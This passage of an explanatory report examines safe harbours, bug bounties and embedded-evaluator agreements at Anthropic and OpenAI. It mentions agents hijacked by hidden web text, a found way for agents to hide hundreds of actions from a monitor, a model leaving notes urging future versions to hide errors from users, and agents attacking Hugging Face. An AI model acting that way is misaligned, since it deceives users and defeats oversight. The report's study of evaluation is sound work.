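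A safe harbour preserves the most independence because the developer doesn't choose who takes part. A bounty can attract skilled people who wouldn't work for free, but it pays only for successful attacks. If 200 people try and fail, the public may never hear about it, though their failures would be useful evidence of how well the safeguards work.

A legal safe harbour doesn't prevent a developer from closing a researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues also want a technical safe harbour, in which developers promise not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension.

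### What developers offer in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent, but the attack must work at least half the time. A malicious web page that hijacked 10 per cent of the agents that read it would fall short of that threshold, even if 10,000 agents read it and it hijacked about 1,000 of them. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

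The public programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them. Researchers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) could use only the Codex desktop app and had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI selects the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they are closer to invited evaluators than to independent researchers. Their pay is also uncertain. If 100 people each spent 40 hours on the challenge and only one won $50,000, the average pay would be $12.50 an hour.

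In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing. It also tells them to do no more than they need to prove that a flaw exists. That limit is reasonable for proving a security flaw, where one successful attempt is enough, but a researcher measuring how often a model misbehaves may need hundreds of attempts.

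Safe harbours have become more common. Piao and colleagues found that by August 2025, about two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of other policies. But a clause that protects someone who reports a stolen password may not protect someone who reports dangerous medical advice from an AI system. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

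HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap in January with a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. Researchers should check for the banner and read the company's rules before testing.

Public pressure has sometimes worked. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, although the paper describes the new wording as still ambiguous.

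### Could a safe harbour protect the wrong people?

A criminal caught asking a model for help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The 2024 proposal tries to prevent this by making protection depend on what people do, whatever they call themselves. To qualify, they must avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. Someone who kept a jailbreak secret and sold it wouldn't qualify. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which covers security research, similarly excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask first if they are unsure what is allowed. In any case, a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

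Judging people afterwards works well for legal protection, because the developer can still sue someone who broke the rules. Approval in advance makes more sense when the developer has relaxed its safeguards or account checks, since a person who has obtained instructions for a biological weapon can't be made to forget them. Universities could give researchers traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. For the most dangerous subjects, a private programme like OpenAI's biology bounty is easier to justify, even though its participants are less independent.

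Honest researchers could also spread dangerous findings by publishing too soon. Under the proposed rules, they would usually keep the details secret for up to 90 days after reporting a flaw, and the coordination centre could set a different period for sensitive cases. But a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, though every organisation that receives a copy still has to protect it.

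Some evidence is too harmful to send. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them. The FLARE-AI form therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

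## Judging the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers who test without an invitation can investigate what they like, but they usually see only what customers see. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to show some outsiders much more. Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September to embed evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman answered that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By mid-November the two companies had announced six arrangements for embedded evaluators. These differ so much that readers can't tell from the phrase "embedded evaluator" what the evaluator could see, whom it could talk to or what it could publish.

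### The five conditions

On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which lists five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators should be independent of AI developers, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
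3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The developer should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board without a manager filtering what they say.
4. Developers shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
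5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among those who signed in a personal capacity, and their employers would benefit from the conditions. The conditions still deserve consideration because they mostly limit the kinds of control that let a developer shape a result. But the signatories didn't say who should choose the evaluator, which was one of the things the Gujarat experiment changed, and they set no minimum length for an evaluation. A developer could therefore meet all five conditions with two-week visits from several evaluators it had picked for their leniency.

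### Faculty at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team models, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. Accenture can also work for other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports.

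Much less is known about how Faculty will work. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but that many details were unsettled. A month later, METR was the only evaluator with that access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed how many people Faculty will send, how long they will stay, which employees they can interview, or what happens if the two sides disagree about a redaction.

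### METR at Anthropic

The terms for METR are clearer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have desks, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can report on the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, a much wider subject than a single model. No end date appears to be public.

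Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. By default, they may not share customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of models. Anthropic worries that model designs could leak because METR also works with other developers, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason.

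METR seems to be paying for its own staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported in September that the two organisations were discussing an arrangement funded by METR. That fits METR's general policy of taking no fees for evaluations.

Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. But there is apparently no neutral party METR can appeal to. The team also has to keep its work from METR colleagues who are on other projects with Anthropic. That reduces the risk of leaks, but it means fewer people at METR can check the team's reasoning against the confidential evidence.

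Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and only the METR team is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The lowest tier therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need, which includes the freedom to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

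The work behind METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. METR controlled the report's conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions meant that the public had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic still considers details of training and computing power too sensitive to publish, so reports by the embedded team may have similar gaps.

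### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

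OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose whether it had done so.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a different task. thezvi quotes much of the announcement and the terms Apollo Research published.

Apollo will send six researchers for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has some reason to ask, because it had earlier reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide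 errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

For this work Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, code, training data, and records of how models reasoned and what training rewarded. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

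Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo might check the monitor's records. If OpenAI refused to confirm her account, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers might then know that information was missing without learning what the engineer had said.

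It isn't clear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, when the work starts or who would settle a dispute.

METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than its task at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and use checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI's description doesn't mention interviews with employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, but OpenAI said the agreement on the second, which covers monitoring, was only preliminary because the scope wasn't settled. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The number of METR staff involved, the length of the work and the detailed publication terms are unclear.

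Transluce has explained its terms most fully. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining whether the company's internal tests are good at catching deception, manipulation and cheating. They will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' full written reasoning, some of the tests, many transcripts and safety documents. According to OpenAI's announcement, they will also have access to researchers who can provide context. Transluce can ask for more and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

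Transluce is unpaid and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may disclose whether they significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full report, but the public will see no results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

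Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use its software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs and to improve how well the resulting models follow their developer's intentions. Goodfire's findings will be read mainly by OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Its staff numbers, pay and rights over redactions are unclear.

### How the agreements compare with the five conditions

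The table uses the conditions in the Forum's letter. Points marked "unclear" may be settled in the contracts themselves.

| Arrangement | Independence and editorial control | Different viewpoints | Openness | Protection from retaliation | Access like a senior employee's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Doubtful, because of Accenture's other business; editorial control unclear | Several evaluators; right to publish disagreements unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Promised in general terms; details unclear |
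| METR at Anthropic | Mostly met; no veto and apparently its own funding | Several evaluators; METR can publish its own conclusions | Mostly met; narrow redactions that METR can dispute; contact with the board unclear | Own funding helps; legal protection unclear | Mostly met; model design usually withheld |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Own conclusions; payment unclear | Several evaluators with separate tasks | Partly met; OpenAI can redact key evidence and must confirm some staff accounts | Unclear | Not met; agreed claims, models and staff |
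| METR at OpenAI | No payment; editorial control unclear | Several evaluators with separate tasks | Mostly unclear; OpenAI can redact | Own funding helps; legal protection unclear | Not met; first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Mostly met; unpaid, with editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff | Several evaluators with separate tasks | Partly met; direct contact with a board committee, but no public results on internal-only models | No fee to lose; legal protection unclear | Not met, by Transluce's own account |
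| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful; the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Several evaluators with separate tasks | Some findings public; limits unclear | Unclear | Unclear beyond its work on training runs |

Of the six arrangements, METR's at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. METR's access covers how the company works, and Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. Judging by the public terms, Transluce has a stronger right of appeal, because it can go to a body that doesn't report to the managers who refused its request. Anthropic could add a similar right without revealing any more secrets to the public.

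OpenAI has embedded more organisations than Anthropic, but it benefits less from having four because it has divided the tasks among them. The Forum's signatories wanted readers to learn where evaluators disagree. If only Apollo examines whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, no second evaluator will be able to disagree with its findings. METR might come across related evidence in its training run, but OpenAI would get a better check if two assessors separately examined the same important claim.

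None of the public terms clearly explains how an evaluator would be protected from a lawsuit or loss of access after a critical report. METR and Transluce have no fee to lose, but both may still want to be invited back.

### Accenture's other business and Goodfire's main readers

Accenture shows how an evaluator can meet one test of independence and fail another. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could probably lose Anthropic as a client and carry on. But the Forum's letter also rules out other significant business with the developer, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to large companies.

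Suppose, to use invented figures, that Accenture earns $20 million a year from evaluating Claude and $300 million from helping companies use it. If a critical report reduced the second business by 10 per cent, Accenture would lose $30 million, more than it earns from the evaluations. Faculty's managers might consider that loss even if the staff doing the evaluations never did.

Accenture also has reason to be candid, because its clients could suffer if Claude behaved dangerously and might blame Accenture for recommending it. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small nonprofit may lack. The conflict would be easier to accept if Accenture published the value of its other Anthropic business, kept the pay of Faculty's evaluators separate from sales, and let Faculty publish without approval from the consulting side. But if the other business is large,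 the letter's condition leaves little room for compromise. Anthropic could still use Faculty's technical work and ask an evaluator without the conflict to write the public conclusions.

Goodfire's position is different because the doubt about its independence comes partly from the purpose of its work. Finding a fault inside a model during training can prevent harm, and OpenAI's researchers are the people who can fix it. But a specialist who helps the developer improve its product is closer to a consultant than to an independent assessor. thezvi makes the same criticism but welcomes the extra help.

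The Information, cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's managers value their independence, or at least thought they could achieve more on their own. Still, a company that has attracted such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. Anthropic's earlier investment in Goodfire could give it a reason to favor Anthropic instead. Neither tie shows that Goodfire would distort a finding, but OpenAI would be misleading people if it counted the firm's debugging work as an outside check on whether the models are safe.

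David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about direct payment, but readers would need disclosures about the six people on the team to judge their personal ties.

### Criticism of the short, narrow assessments

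Most critics of OpenAI's announcement compared it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. That fits OpenAI's descriptions, which list contact with researchers only for Apollo and Transluce. She also pointed out that none of the four can read Slack, which employees use to message one another.

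An evaluator who can search internal messages might find doubts or warnings that staff discussed but left out of official documents. Interviews could uncover the same concerns, but an employee who isn't on the approved list may think contacting an assessor is too risky, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

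thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important gap in what they cover. Apollo could establish that a model's training gave it no reason to deceive anyone, but readers still wouldn't know whether managers had waited for the safety tests they had promised. METR can examine such questions at Anthropic.

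The short pilots also fit poorly with what evaluators have asked for. In a post of 1 October, listed on Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify a developer's claims about scheming. Its pilot lasts four months, so it would give Apollo no right to examine a model trained in the fifth month, which could behave quite differently.

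Another criticism is that METR's team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it.

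Krell's criticism applies most strongly to reassuring reports. A small team can still be very useful when it finds problems. METR and Redwood needed only two researchers and three weeks to find serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring.

### What the companies say in reply

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims being examined. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request a formal statement from OpenAI about something they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

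No settled standards exist, as Anthropic said in September. This could explain why the companies are still working out rules on publication. It is a weaker explanation for blocking Slack or limiting METR to one training run when METR had proposed something broader. Altman also didn't need an industry standard to know what an OpenAI employee can see.

OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. They plausibly do, since the Accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. The agreements can therefore satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's promise.

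The security concern is more persuasive. Evaluators could leak information by accident, and attackers also target them. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, and it gave METR broad access while withholding a few kinds of information. OpenAI could do the same with Slack by excluding channels that discuss customers, legal advice or model designs.

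Some evidence also suggests that these arrangements improve with time. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't tell the public whether OpenAI had redacted their summary. In November, Apollo and Transluce secured the right to say how redactions affected their work. Anthropic became more open during its negotiations in October, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results influence release decisions. That would begin to fill the gap in OpenAI's programme, but they haven't finalised the details. Readers can better judge OpenAI's promise of deeper access once they know whether the follow-up takes place and what Transluce can see.

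### How to read a favourable report

None of the embedded evaluators appears to have published findings from these arrangements by the end of November 2026. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January, and Apollo has given no start date.

Suppose Transluce then reports that OpenAI's tests caught 90 per cent of the deception in two released models. A reader could reasonably conclude that the tests worked well on those models, for the kinds of deception Transluce tried. But the same tests might have caught only 50 per cent in an internal model, and the agreement would prevent Transluce from publishing that figure. The omission could matter a lot, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model OpenAI had never meant to release. The Safety and Security Committee would see both figures, so readers would have to rely on it to act on the lower one.

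Suppose Apollo reads 30,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If it would have recognised every attempt, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI's staff ran 10 million such sessions in the same period, up to about 1,000 could still contain an attempt. The finding would be good evidence that subversion was rare in the models and months Apollo examined. It wouldn't cover a model outside the agreement, and a model that was good at hiding its intentions could have fooled Apollo as well.

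A favourable report from METR's team at Anthropic could support wider conclusions. If METR found that managers had followed the company's safety policy for a particular release, readers could give that finding real weight, because the team can compare decision records with what employees say. Readers should still check how METR chose the records it read, whether Anthropic refused anything it asked for, and whether METR disputed any redactions. A sentence such as "we saw no evidence that the company broke its policy" means much less if the team had time to examine only two of the company's ten most important decisions.

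Readers should be more cautious about a favourable report from Faculty until they know who approved the text and how much other business Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has with Anthropic. A critical report would be more convincing, since Faculty would be publishing it against Accenture's commercial interests.
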